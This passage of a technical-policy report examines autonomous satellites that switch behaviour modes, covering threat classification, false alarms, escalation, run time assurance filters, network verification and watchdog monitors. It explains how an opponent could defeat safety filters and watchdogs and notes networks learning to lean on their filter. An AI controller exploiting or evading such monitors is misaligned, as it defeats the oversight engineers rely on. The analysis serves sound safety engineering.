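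The teams disagreed about whether some events had crossed a threshold, partly because there are so few precedents. They found the phrase "act of war" unhelpful and preferred to ask which acts deserved a response. They thought public red lines could speed up decisions but would encourage opponents to operate just below them. Any fixed threshold in software involves the same trade-off.

The participants came from the United States and friendly countries, so the workshop is weak evidence of how Chinese or Russian officers would judge the same events. Galbreath and colleagues also recommend more spending on space weapons, which is close to their institute's purpose. The disagreement over thresholds is still useful evidence, because the participants were specialists who had two days to talk and were not under attack.

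### Training a classifier on their answers

An engineer could ask experts like these to label thousands of recorded events and train a network to predict the labels. The network would inherit their disagreement. Suppose ten experts study the same close approach and six call it hostile. Training commonly adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called cross-entropy:

*L* = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

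Here *q* is the share of experts who chose "hostile" and *p* is the network's output. *L* is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the ideal output is 0.6. This is a forecast of the share of experts who would choose "hostile", but an operator could easily misread it as a 60 percent chance of an attack. If the engineer keeps only the majority answer, the ideal output rises to 1 and no longer reflects the experts' disagreement.

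The labels also go out of date. Workshop participants said that actions that would have seemed highly escalatory ten years earlier had become routine. A network trained on the older judgements would raise an alarm at everyday jamming, and one trained today might fail to flag something that a future commander finds intolerable.

A safer design would train the network to recognise measurable events, such as a change of orbit or a rise in noise at one frequency, and let people decide whether those events are hostile. The experts would still disagree, but about a described event instead of an unexplained score.

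### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks are rare compared with faults, so even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one of 10,000 anomalies is hostile, and the detector catches 99 percent of hostile anomalies and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It will almost certainly catch the attack, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

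Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *o* is the odds that an anomaly is hostile before the detector's report, the odds after an alarm are:

*o* × (detection rate/false-alarm rate)

The starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99. One alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 101. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality agrees, the odds rise by another factor of 99, to almost even. Agreement from a third such sensor would bring the probability to about 99 percent.

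This reasoning holds only if the two sensors' false alarms are independent. But two receivers of the same model may fail in the same heat, and a solar storm can disturb both a radio and a navigation unit. In the next table, a set share of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that always triggers the second sensor too.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False alarms on both sensors | Chance that a double alarm is real |
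|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| One in ten | 11 | 8% |
| Half | 51 | 2% |
| All | 100 | 1% |

Even a modest overlap between two sensors' errors removes most of the benefit of the second sensor. A radar on the ground and a camera on the satellite are therefore more useful together than two identical cameras, even if each camera is more accurate than the radar. However, if both sensors must agree, the pair will miss about twice as many real attacks as one sensor alone.

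A low probability doesn't mean that the satellite should ignore every alarm. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *B* the benefit of responding to a real attack and *C* the cost of responding to a false one, a response is worthwhile on average when:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If only one alarm in a hundred is a real attack, *B* has to be about 100 times *C*. Closing a shutter for a minute to save an expensive camera could easily pass this test. Jamming a neighbouring satellite almost certainly wouldn't, because 99 times out of a hundred it would mean interfering with somebody who had done nothing.

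During a war, an alarm should carry more weight, as should a missed contact. If one anomaly in a hundred is hostile, the same single alarm has an even chance of being real. But using higher starting odds of an attack in conflict mode can create a loop. Alarms put the satellite into conflict mode, the higher odds make later anomalies look hostile, and those anomalies keep it in that mode. People with a wider view of the situation should therefore set the starting odds, and the satellite's own alarms should not raise them.

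### An opponent who influences the assessment

The calculation above treats detection and false-alarm rates as fixed, which holds only for natural events such as solar storms, since these don't change in response to a better sensor. An opponent can look for events that the software handles badly.

An opponent might try to provoke a switch in behaviour so that the satellite wastes fuel or stops transmitting. The opponent would also learn something about the satellite's limits from its reaction. Repeated false alarms can wear out ground operators, who may eventually raise the threshold for switching or turn the function off.

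An opponent may instead want to prevent a switch. Pattern-of-life software learns what is normal from recent behaviour, so it is vulnerable to gradual change. If visits become slightly closer every month, each one may look ordinary beside the last. Participants in the Mitchell workshop called the same effect on people "boiling the frog", and Galbreath and colleagues warn that opponents can test US thresholds while slowly expanding what passes as acceptable. An opponent could also act during a solar storm, when operators expect trouble and have a natural explanation for it.

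Owners can make deception harder without knowing which trick to expect. They can keep a long-term baseline that recent visits don't alter, compare sensors that work on different physical principles, and run tests in which people try to fool the assessment. None of these measures is guaranteed to work, so it is safer to assume that somebody will eventually trigger the wrong mode, and to set each mode's permissions so that the result is tolerable.

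### Two satellites that react to each other

A mistake can spread beyond the satellite that made it. Suppose a visitor drifts towards Petrel after an engine fault. Petrel moves away, but its burn puts it on a path that crosses the visitor's orbit an hour later. The visitor's owner, who knows the approach was an accident, now sees a military satellite manoeuvring towards its spacecraft. If the visitor also has software that responds to threats, it may move too, and Petrel's software will treat that as further evidence of pursuit.

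In a simple model of such an exchange, each satellite responds to the other's activity with a fixed multiple of it, *r* for Petrel and *s* for the visitor. "Activity" could mean the size of a burn or the power of a transmission. Each complete round multiplies the activity by *rs*, so the exchange dies away if *rs* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

With *r* = 1.5 and *s* = 0.8, the factor *rs* is 1.2, and ten rounds multiply the activity by about six. The pair escalates even though the visitor's software always responds with less than it receives. Neither owner can calculate *rs* alone, because each would need the other's settings, which are probably secret.

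Something similar happened harmlessly between two Amazon booksellers in 2011. One seller's program set its price for a biology book at 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. The price passed $23 million before a person stepped in.

Orbital mechanics slows this process, but not always enough. If each satellite took ten minutes to detect and respond to a burn, the two could exchange eight moves during one of Petrel's 83-minute gaps in contact, before either crew could explain the first. Jamming and frequency changes could alternate within seconds.

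Limiting the total response breaks the pattern. Petrel might be allowed one avoidance burn per encounter and then have to hold its new course until a person has reviewed the situation, unless a collision is imminent. Fuel also limits the response, but a satellite that has run out is of little use.

### A near miss without an enemy

In 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus to avoid Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's first 60 Starlink satellites (ESA, 2019). The case shows that satellite operators can coordinate poorly even when neither is hostile and they have plenty of time.

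US tracking data gave about a week's warning that ESA's Aeolus satellite and a Starlink satellite would pass close to each other at 11:02 UTC on Monday, 2 September. ESA contacted the Starlink team on the Wednesday before, and the team replied within a day that it didn't plan to act. On Thursday evening, the probability of a collision first passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for a manoeuvre. By Sunday it was about 1 in 1,000, and ESA decided to raise Aeolus's orbit by 350 metres. Aeolus fired its thrusters on Monday morning, half an orbit before the pass, and made contact as expected about half an hour after the pass.

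ESA's and SpaceX's accounts did not quite match. According to Gizmodo Australia (2019), SpaceX said it never received the expected alert about the risk. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said "No one was at fault here" and blamed the lack of traffic rules and of a better way to negotiate than email.

ESA could move safely because it knew that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. If each satellite had chosen its own avoidance move based on a forecast of the other's path, they could have moved into each other's way. This reliance on predictability is awkward for military planners who want their satellites to be unpredictable.

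ESA concludes that satellites need more automation, including automatic coordination of manoeuvres so that they don't conflict. This is reasonable for civil traffic, because operators can't coordinate thousands of satellites by email. But it depends on operators sharing their plans, and opponents in a crisis have reasons to hide theirs. Both sides would still benefit from a narrow rule about which spacecraft gives way when two are about to collide.

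### Missile-warning satellites

A misunderstanding would be most dangerous near the satellites that watch for nuclear attack. These satellites detect the heat of missile engines and are part of the system for nuclear command, control and communications. Participants in the Mitchell workshop clearly distinguished losing a commercial or military satellite from losing part of the nuclear system, according to slides that Galbreath and colleagues published with their findings. One of the workshop's day-90 scenarios included attacks on US warning satellites in geostationary orbit during an invasion of Taiwan.

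An attack on missile-warning satellites could have a limited aim, because many of them also detect conventional missiles. China, for example, might attack them to protect its conventional missile force without planning to use nuclear weapons. US leaders would see only that they had lost part of their nuclear warning, which they would also expect before a nuclear first strike. In 2018 the US government said it might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning systems.

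*What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes increasingly sophisticated close approaches by Chinese satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where the United States keeps important warning satellites. Most are probably inspections or practice, but a crew watching one near a warning satellite still has to decide how much doubt about its purpose to accept.

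Warning satellites can also be wrong without any interference. On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflected from high clouds triggered the sensors of a Soviet satellite system, which reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and partly because ground radars hadn't confirmed it. The satellite system had neither an independent sensor to check against nor information about how a war would probably begin.

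Adaptive behaviour could add new risks. If a warning satellite closes its shutter against a suspected laser, it protects its sensor but creates the blind spot its owner fears most. If it goes silent to avoid detection, its owner may think somebody has destroyed it. A sensible design would limit these satellites to small protective steps, keep them reporting at all times and ensure a second satellite covers the same area before the first stops observing.

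An inspection satellite that automatically evades or follows its neighbour might also chase a missile-warning satellite that was only moving out of its way. Software that treats every neighbour alike could therefore turn a routine inspection into a nuclear scare. A list of satellites that the software must not approach in any mode would be a simple safeguard.

### A software opponent for training

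The Space Force already practises against a simulated opponent that reacts. Its opponent is TALOS (Thinking Agent for Logical Operations and Strategy), a program from the US company Slingshot Aerospace that imitates satellites in simulations. Other programs simulate friendly forces and act as referees. Breaking Defense's *Space Force taps Slingshot to build AI adversaries for orbital wargames* (2026) reports an 18-month, $27 million contract that includes TALOS, after an earlier $25 million award for tests.

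Slingshot says TALOS responds to what trainees do instead of following a fixed script. Slingshot trained TALOS on the company's own observations of real satellites and says the company tracks about 95 percent of all satellite-sized objects. The 57th Space Aggressor Squadron, which plays the enemy in exercises, has used TALOS to simulate threats, according to Via Satellite's *Slingshot Aerospace Debuts AI Agent for Spacecraft Operations Training* (2025). These accounts describe a training tool and do not suggest that TALOS flies real satellites.

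Such a tool could help with the problem of two satellites reacting to each other. Engineers could run one adaptive program against another thousands of times, look for settings that make the exchange escalate, and add limits before anything flies. Operators could also practise recognising an innocent approach, provided that some exercises contain no attack, since crews who meet only hostile visitors in training will learn to expect them.

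TALOS's data are also its main weakness. Slingshot has observed satellites in peacetime and during wars on the ground, but nobody has seen a large battle in orbit. A program can learn from observations how Russian satellites approach other satellites, but not how Russia would fight for control of an orbit, so the program or its users have to rely on assumptions about that. If engineers train a threat detector on battles simulated with TALOS, the detector will recognise the enemy those assumptions describe.

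### Restraint has risks too

These dangers suggest that a satellite should do little without human involvement, but a slow or passive satellite is also at risk. An attacker can plan weeks ahead against a target that never manoeuvres. Galbreath and colleagues argue that each hostile act without a meaningful response sets a new norm, and that delay leaves the initiative with the aggressor. They add that a response that comes too late loses legitimacy. Hesitation over who is responsible can lead to an underreaction or an unintended escalation.

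This is a good argument for evasion and passive protection, which work only if they come in time, but a weaker one for fast retaliation. The workshop's participants wanted responses that were proportionate and that allies would regard as lawful. Meeting either condition depends on knowing who acted and whether they meant to. A satellite that retaliates within seconds can't establish either, and its owner would have to defend the decision afterwards with whatever the sensors had recorded.

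Galbreath and colleagues describe another way to gain time, which is to use satellites that can keep working through an attack or that the owner can quickly replace. This reduces the pressure to respond at once. If Petrel is one of 20 similar satellites, the navy loses only about 5 percent of its images without it and can wait for better evidence. The pressure to act on a doubtful alarm is much greater if Petrel is the only one, because the navy would lose all its images. Spare satellites may therefore do as much to prevent a mistaken escalation as a more accurate threat detector, and their benefit doesn't depend on signals an opponent could fake.

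## Can the behaviour be verified?

Engineers can prove that a small neural network obeys simple physical limits in a simplified model of orbital flight. For larger networks they rely on testing and on run time assurance, the monitor that checks each command in flight. All of these methods depend on assumptions about the other spacecraft, and an opponent has no reason to behave as assumed.

Hand-written software can fail too. Hobbs and colleagues note in their account of STARS that NASA's DART spacecraft, which followed pre-programmed instructions, had a series of faults in 2005 and hit the satellite it was supposed to approach. But engineers can at least read such instructions, unlike a network's weights.

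### Proof before flight

A test shows what a network did from the starting points somebody tried, while a proof covers every starting point in a region. Researchers usually want to prove *safety*, which means that something bad, such as docking too fast, never happens, and *liveness*, which means that something good, such as arriving, eventually happens.

The STARS team and researchers at Stanford University proved that a network docking one spacecraft with another in a two-dimensional simulation reaches the target from anywhere in a bounded region around it without breaking a speed limit. The limit is 0.2 metres per second, plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre of distance from the target. The target is passive, and the craft's state consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity.

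In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) first simplified the problem. They used a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, instead of the original 256, and trained it to start from at most 5 metres away instead of 150. They also replaced the neurons' smooth response curve with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

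A ReLU neuron is either on or off, so the network amounts to a collection of linear formulas, one for each pattern of on and off neurons. Forty neurons have about a trillion patterns, and 512 have about 10¹⁵⁴. The program Marabou searches for an input that breaks the required property, ruling out most patterns in groups. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the region being checked.

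The team's first method, *k*-induction, checks that within *k* steps either the craft's distance from the target or its speed falls by a minimum amount. Speed can't fall below zero, so the craft must eventually move towards the target. Mandal and colleagues split an area reaching 25 metres from the target in each direction into 71 regions and verified them all, with *k* between 1 and 12. Each region took about three minutes on average and 72 minutes at most. Marabou had found counterexamples for the original network. In one, the craft started less than a metre from its target, flew steadily away and turned round only after many steps.

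This result doesn't show that the craft arrives, only that it eventually moves in the right direction. The complete proof came from a second method, which Mandal and colleagues summarise and *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes in more detail. The researchers train a second network alongside the controller. It assigns a number *V* to every state, and Marabou checks four conditions:

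- In every starting state, *V* is at most β.
- In every unsafe state, *V* is at least δ, which is greater than β.
- *V* never falls below a floor, γ.
- Outside the goal, if *V* is at most β, each step lowers it by at least ε, a positive number.

The craft starts with *V* at β or below, and *V* can only fall, so the craft never enters an unsafe state. *V* can't fall forever, so the craft must reach the goal. With β = 10, γ = 0 and ε = 0.1, it arrives within 100 steps. Whenever Marabou finds a state that breaks a condition, the researchers add it to the training data and retrain both networks.

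The researchers simulated each candidate controller on 4,000 random runs. Even small networks learned to dock fairly easily, but large ones didn't reliably obey the speed limit.

### Why proofs don't scale yet

Hobbs and colleagues call the docking proof state of the art, but add that such methods still work only for simple motion and for networks with few inputs and outputs. Dividing each of the four state variables into ten ranges gives 10,000 combinations to check. A spacecraft that moves and rotates in three dimensions has at least 12 variables, which would give at least a trillion combinations.

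Errors also build up over time. Many tools calculate a box that is certain to contain every state the craft could reach in one step, and then repeat the calculation from that box. The box has to be slightly too large to guarantee this. If each step makes it 5 percent too wide, after 40 steps it is about seven times its correct width, and it may overlap an unsafe region that the real craft never enters. Mandal and colleagues tried several methods of this kind on the docking problem, and all failed.

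In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, a tool that splits a box when it is too large to settle the question and processes many pieces at once on a graphics chip. They compared it with five other tools on 12 standard problems. CLIPPER certified six of the eight problems without a known counterexample. One of these, a controller that turns a rigid body with six state variables, took 3.5 seconds. But none of the six tools could certify the two-dimensional docking problem with its original, larger network. Four gave no conclusive answer, and two couldn't handle that type of network.

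The docking problem has fewer variables than the rotation problem, so the number of variables can't be the only obstacle. Network size is probably part of the reason. An inconclusive answer means only that the tool's estimate was too loose to tell whether the network is safe. The comparison also used models that advance in separate time steps, so a certificate doesn't cover what happens between steps.

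Another approach is to limit the network's role. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) studies docking with a classical controller whose commands a network only adjusts, and measures how strongly an unexpected push can affect the motion. This analysis is useful for dealing with a noisy thruster, but none of these studies proves anything about a network that has to evade a pursuer.

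### The safe set

Run time assurance avoids most of these difficulties because engineers don't have to prove anything about the network, only that the monitor, or filter, can always keep the satellite within its limits, whatever commands the network outputs.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) starts from two sets of states. A state *s* describes the satellite by values such as its position and velocity. Each limit is a function φᵢ(*s*) that is zero or positive when the satellite obeys that limit. For a minimum distance of 10 metres, φᵢ is the distance minus 10. One of the two sets, the *allowable set*, contains every state that obeys all the limits now.

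The *safe set*, *C*, is smaller and contains only states from which the satellite can keep obeying the limits for ever with the thrusters it has. A satellite 11 metres from its neighbour and closing at 1 metre per second is still allowed, but it is outside *C* if it can't stop within a metre.

Engineers can describe *C* with a formula, which is fast to check but may be hard to find. Otherwise the filter can simulate a backup manoeuvre from the current state and see whether it breaks a limit. The filter can look only a limited time ahead, so this method gives a full guarantee only if the manoeuvre ends in a state that is safe indefinitely. A typical choice is an ellipse around the other craft that the satellite can follow without fuel. With *x* as the distance above the other craft, *y* as the distance ahead of it and *n* as 2π divided by the orbital period, it enters such an ellipse when:

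*x*′ = *ny*/2 and *y*′ = −2*nx*

### Two kinds of filter

The switching filter either accepts the network's command or replaces it. Let *w* be the command that the network wants, *g* the command from a verified backup controller and *u* the command that the thrusters receive. Let *s*⁺ be the predicted state one time step later if the satellite carries out *w*. Then:

*u* = *w* if *s*⁺ is in *C*, and *u* = *g* otherwise

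The optimisation filter changes the command as little as possible. It chooses the *u* that minimises:

‖*u* − *w*‖²

subject to, for every limit *i*:

*h*ᵢ′ + α(*h*ᵢ) ≥ 0

The double bars stand for the size of the difference between the two commands. Each *h*ᵢ is a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and *h*ᵢ′ is its rate of change under the command *u*. The function α grows with *h*ᵢ and is zero when *h*ᵢ is zero. *h*ᵢ can therefore fall quickly when the satellite is far from the edge, but it can't fall at the edge, so the satellite can't cross.

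The filter calculates the rate of change from the satellite's equations of motion:

*h*ᵢ′ = ∇*h*ᵢ · (*f*(*s*) + *G*(*s*)*u*)

Here ∇*h*ᵢ shows how *h*ᵢ changes with each part of the state, *f* is the natural motion in orbit and *G* is the effect of the thrusters. For a given state, the condition on *u* is linear, so the problem is quick to solve.

For example, if the speed *v* is limited to 1 metre per second, then *h* = 1 − *v*. With α(*h*) = 0.05*h*, the filter allows an acceleration of at most 0.05(1 − *v*). Suppose the network commands 0.02 metres per second squared. At 0.5 metres per second, the filter allows up to 0.025, so it passes the command on unchanged. At 0.9 metres per second, it reduces the acceleration to 0.005.

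The switching filter is simpler and needs less computing, but its interventions can be abrupt. The optimisation filter intervenes more smoothly and can handle many limits at once, unless they conflict and no command satisfies them all. Dunlap and colleagues therefore suggest several layers. If the filter fails, or an operator wants to pause, a backup controller takes over until a set condition is met. The last layer is an emergency response such as safe mode. An opponent who can force the satellite through these layers can stop its work without damaging it.

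### The STARS limits

Hobbs and colleagues list 11 constraints but mention 14 elsewhere in the same paper. The settings in the table come from *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023), which simulates several satellites inspecting a passive one.

| Constraint | What the satellite has to do | Setting in the 2023 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe separation | Avoid colliding with the target or another inspector | At least 10 m between centres |
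| Speed near the target | Slow down as it approaches | 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s per metre |
| Keep-in zone | Stay near the target | Within 1,000 m |
| Passive safety | Stay on a path that remains clear if the thrusters fail | Clear for 500 seconds |
| Velocity limits | Avoid moving fast along any axis | 1 m/s |
| Sun exclusion | Keep sensitive sensors from pointing at the Sun | At least 30 degrees away |
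| Communication | Keep an orientation that allows ground contact | Not simulated |
| Temperature | Keep every part from getting too hot or cold | Not simulated |
| Battery charge | Keep an orientation that generates enough power | Not simulated |
| Rotation limits | Avoid turning too fast | Not simulated |
| Fuel | Stay within a total allowance | 20 m/s of velocity change |

The fuel limit needs separate treatment because the filter uses fuel to enforce the other limits. Before the fuel allowance runs out, a switching filter moves the satellite onto an ellipse it can follow without using fuel, and the satellite stays there. It still avoids the target but may break some of the other limits. An opponent who provokes enough avoidance moves could therefore force a satellite with this filter into a predictable orbit.

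Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs ran 2,000 simulations, each with five inspector satellites. A central filter for all five kept them within every limit in every run. When each inspector had its own filter, at least one limit was broken in about 9 percent of the runs, always involving the rule against pointing a sensor at the Sun while looking at another inspector. The separate filters were designed on the assumption that each satellite could use full thrust to obey that rule, but some satellites needed the thrust to stay within other limits at the same time. Without the rule, the separate filters also kept the satellites within every limit in every run.

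The 2,000 runs produced no failures, which suggests with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in similar situations is below about 0.15 percent. But the satellites had no active primary controller in those runs, so the filters never had to correct an unsafe command from one. A separate test, with far fewer simulations, used a controller built to break the limits.

### Networks that lean on the filter

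The STARS team also ran an ablation, training networks with and without a filter to see how it affected what they learned. The filter could guide a network towards safe and successful behaviour. But unless the reward included a penalty for each intervention, the network came to depend on the filter, flying into riskier states that the filter then had to correct.

If the filter prevents every collision and the network is not penalised when it intervenes, training gives the network no incentive to brake. Its results with the filter on then look excellent even though it would fly badly alone. Engineers therefore have to count how often the filter intervenes, as well as how often the satellite stays safe, and repeat the tests with the filter off.

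A network that depends on the filter is a particular problem for a satellite with several modes. If the satellite's conflict mode turns a limit off, a network trained with that limit in place may exceed it.

### The opponent in the proof

Suppose Petrel and another spacecraft are approaching each other in a straight line at 1 metre per second. Petrel can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared and has to keep 20 metres away. If *c* is the closing speed, *a* the braking acceleration and *m* the margin, the filter has to act at a distance *d* of:

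*d* = *m* + *c*²/(2*a*)

The second term is the stopping distance, which is 50 metres here, so the filter acts at 70 metres. This calculation leaves out the small effects of orbital motion, and it assumes that the other craft coasts. If the other craft accelerates towards Petrel at a rate *e*, the closing speed falls only at the rate *a* − *e*, and the distance becomes:

*d* = *m* + *c*²/(2(*a* − *e*))

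| What the other craft does | Stopping distance | Distance at which the filter has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes as hard as Petrel | 25 m | 45 m |
| Coasts | 50 m | 70 m |
| Accelerates towards Petrel at 0.005 m/s² | 100 m | 120 m |
| Accelerates towards Petrel at 0.009 m/s² | 500 m | 520 m |
| Accelerates towards Petrel at 0.01 m/s² or more | Petrel can't stop the approach by braking | No distance is enough |

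If the filter does not act until the two craft are 70 metres apart, and the opposing craft then accelerates towards the other at 0.005 metres per second squared, the guarantee fails. The craft are still closing at 0.71 metres per second when they reach the 20-metre margin. If nothing else changes, they collide at about 0.55 metres per second, 90 seconds after the filter acted. The opposing craft needs less than half a metre per second of velocity change to cause the collision.

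The filter's mathematics is correct in every row of the table, but each proof holds only if the opponent behaves as assumed. The 2023 inspection filter assumes that the target is passive and that two inspectors approaching each other will both brake. This is reasonable for satellites with the same owner. Against a satellite with a different owner, a filter that does not act until the two are 45 metres apart would act too late, even if the other satellite only coasted.

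Hobbs and colleagues mention a version of the filter that can withstand unexpected disturbances up to a known size. Engineers could treat an opponent's thrust as such a disturbance, but they would have to guess its maximum. A cautious guess makes the satellite less useful, because an inspector that has to stop 520 metres away may not be able to see its target. Petrel could also dodge sideways instead of braking, but the opponent could turn as well, so the guarantee would still depend on the opponent's thrust.

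### What modes add to the work

Four modes have 12 ordered transitions, three out of each mode, and engineers have to check every one.

The STARS interface also lets an operator turn each of 11 constraints on or off, which gives 2,048 settings. Operators can also rank the constraints by priority, in almost 40 million possible orders, and change the numerical limits. Nobody can test every combination. A military owner could approve one fixed setting for each of the four modes, which leaves four settings and 12 transitions to check, and allow free choice of settings only in the laboratory.

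When a conflict mode relaxes some limits, the filter still guarantees the others, provided that their proofs don't rely on the limits that changed, but they often do. In the 2023 study, a 12-kilogram satellite with a 1-newton thruster can accelerate at up to 0.083 metres per second squared. The proof that it can always slow down near its target requires a minimum acceleration that depends on its top speed. At a top speed of 1 metre per second, that minimum is about 0.008 metres per second squared, well within the thruster's capacity. If a conflict mode raised the top speed to 11 metres per second, the minimum would be about 0.091, more than the thruster can provide. The proof for the approach limit would then fail, even though that limit hadn't changed.

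Returning to a stricter mode can also break the guarantee, because the proof applies only if the satellite starts inside the safe set. Suppose Petrel's margin is 20 metres in conflict and 50 metres in peace, and it is closing at 1 metre per second on a craft coasting 80 metres away. In conflict mode it is safe, because it does not have to brake until it is 70 metres away. In peace mode it should have started braking at 100 metres. If it switches to peace mode and brakes at once, it will stop 30 metres away, 20 metres inside the new limit.

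The satellite therefore needs a transition rule, such as keeping the old margin until it has moved away. A minimum time in each mode doesn't solve this, because the satellite may be just as close when the time is up.

### Watchdogs and false alarms

A satellite can stay within every limit while its network makes decisions that no engineer has tested. Watchdogs look for such decisions so that a backup can take over. AFRL's July announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate for its watchdog, which ran in shadow mode.

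A simple watchdog could compare the network's inputs with its training data:

*D* = sum of ((*o*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)/σᵢ)²

Here *o*ᵢ is an input, *m*ᵢ its average in training and σᵢ its usual spread. With 39 inputs, as on InnoCube, *D* would average 39 in familiar conditions, and the watchdog would raise an alarm when *D* was much higher. This method can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. For example, a low battery and a long imaging task may each have been common in training but never have occurred together. The method also can't detect a bad decision in a familiar situation.

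A watchdog that checks once a second and is wrong once in 10,000 checks would raise about nine false alarms a day. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms from random noise, but a faulty sensor can give the same wrong reading every time.

In peacetime, a false alarm means Petrel loses little more than some images while the backup is in control. During an attack, it could hand control to a simpler program at the worst moment. Operators may therefore want to make the watchdog less sensitive in the conflict mode, but that is also when the satellite is most likely to meet conditions its engineers never tested. An opponent who knows how the watchdog works could also create unusual conditions to make the more predictable backup take over from the network.

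### Radiation and software updates

A proof applies to one exact set of weights, and radiation in orbit can change them by flipping bits. InnoCube's network file has about 840,000 bits. If a computer stores a weight of 0.5 as an ordinary 32-bit number, flipping its least important bit changes the weight by less than a ten-millionth, but flipping another bit turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸ and makes the network's output useless.

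The satellite can protect itself by checking the file regularly against a stored checksum and reloading it from a clean copy. Memory that corrects single-bit errors also helps. The filter needs at least as much protection as the network. Ideally, it should also have its own processor, because one fault could otherwise disable both.

The processors that best resist radiation are often a decade or more behind those used on the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues. In AFRL's laboratory, the STARS networks and most versions of the filter took less than 2 milliseconds per command on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, fast enough for ten commands a second. The commercial processors are not guaranteed to resist radiation, and the radiation-tolerant ones can make more errors than the most resistant type.

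An owner can deliberately change the weights by uploading a new network after launch, as AFRL did, but the proofs and test results for the old network then no longer apply. Checking all 71 regions again for the small docking network would take less than four hours, if the new network behaves as well as the old one. If a satellite has four modes and engineers replace one policy, they also have to retest six of the 12 transitions, three into that policy's mode and three out of it. During a war they would be under pressure to skip some of this work, especially if an opponent had just found a weakness in the old policy.

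### Testing without a war to learn from

Engineers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. Nobody has that many records of satellites under attack, and not even a few dozen are public and detailed enough to use as trials. Engineers can simulate 3,000 attacks in an afternoon, but those trials are only as realistic as the simulated opponent.

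A good peacetime record is weak evidence about the conflict mode, because a network's overall failure rate depends on how many of the situations are unfamiliar. Suppose a network fails in 0.1 percent of familiar situations and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. If 1 percent of situations in peacetime are unfamiliar, it fails about 0.4 percent of the time. If that share rises to 40 percent in a war, the same network fails about 12 percent of the time.

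Engineers can still test many of the physical parts. They can measure how thrusters, wheels and sensors behave, vary those values in the simulator and fly the satellite through harmless manoeuvres. In the STARS drone laboratory, the controller received real measurements as feedback, and the system stayed on task within its limits. The opponent's tactics are much harder to measure, so engineers also have to test the finished policy against new opponents trained to beat it.

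### Looking for hazards beyond the network

An accident can happen even when every component works as its engineers intended. Systems theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for such accidents by examining the commands that people and programs give each other. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a neural network protected by a run time filter. They believe they were the first to do this. They analysed a hypothetical aircraft test in which the network flies a wingman into formation with a piloted aircraft, while the filter prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside the test range.

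They identified five kinds of accident, six hazards and 14 common causes, such as lost communications, failed sensors and a distracted pilot. Entering prohibited airspace counts as one kind of accident, partly because other countries could mistake it for aggression. They could also mistake a satellite's close approach in orbit for aggression.

STPA treats a command as unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to an order for Petrel to make an avoidance burn.

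| Error | Example on Petrel |
|---|---|
| Someone or something gives the command when it shouldn't | A faulty sensor reports a nearby object, and Petrel moves into a third satellite's path |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The filter uses a wrong position and detects no danger |
| It comes too early or too late | The filter waits until 70 metres when it needed 120 |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The engine keeps running and uses fuel that Petrel needs for the next encounter |

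In the second row, even if the filter's calculations are perfect, a single bad signal misleads both the filter and the network if they take their position from the same receiver. The aircraft study links the loss of GPS to three of its six hazards.

The planned aircraft would have three layers of protection: the filter, a second monitor that checks the aircraft's speed and angles, and a human pilot who can take over at any time. A satellite has no pilot aboard, and Petrel is out of contact with its operators for much of each orbit. The aircraft study also assumes good weather, a scripted flight and no adversary, although it lists a malicious actor taking control of the aircraft among its common causes and links this to all six hazards. A military satellite would need a new analysis that includes the opponent from the start, as well as the mode selector and the people who give it orders.

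### A safe manoeuvre can still be a bad decision

All the STARS constraints concern measurable quantities such as distance, speed, temperature and fuel. A filter can show that Petrel stayed 20 metres from its neighbour and never exceeded 1 metre per second, but not that the neighbour was hostile, that Petrel had permission to approach or that approaching was wise. Petrel could obey all 11 constraints while following another country's missile-warning satellite and frightening the government that depends on it.

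A commander can also have a good reason to break a limit, and might accept a blinded camera or an overheated battery to avoid a collision. The filter can carry out that choice if engineers have given collision avoidance priority over the camera and battery limits, but a barrier function cannot determine how much a camera is worth.

Some political decisions translate into physical limits. The filter could enforce a ban on approaching missile-warning satellites as reliably as any other distance limit. Somebody would still have to decide which satellites the ban covers and whether a commander may lift it in a war.

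## Who may authorise a change of mode?

Under US rules, commanders, not satellites, hold the authority to use force. Whoever changes a satellite's mode should therefore have the authority to approve everything its software may then do on its own. A duty officer might put Petrel, the invented radar satellite, into a mode that lets it dodge, but not into one that lets it jam a nearby satellite. The main public US documents don't state this rule for satellites. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons comes closest, but it doesn't apply to an unarmed satellite that moves out of the way, and it may exempt a jammer from its most senior review.

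### How rules of engagement work

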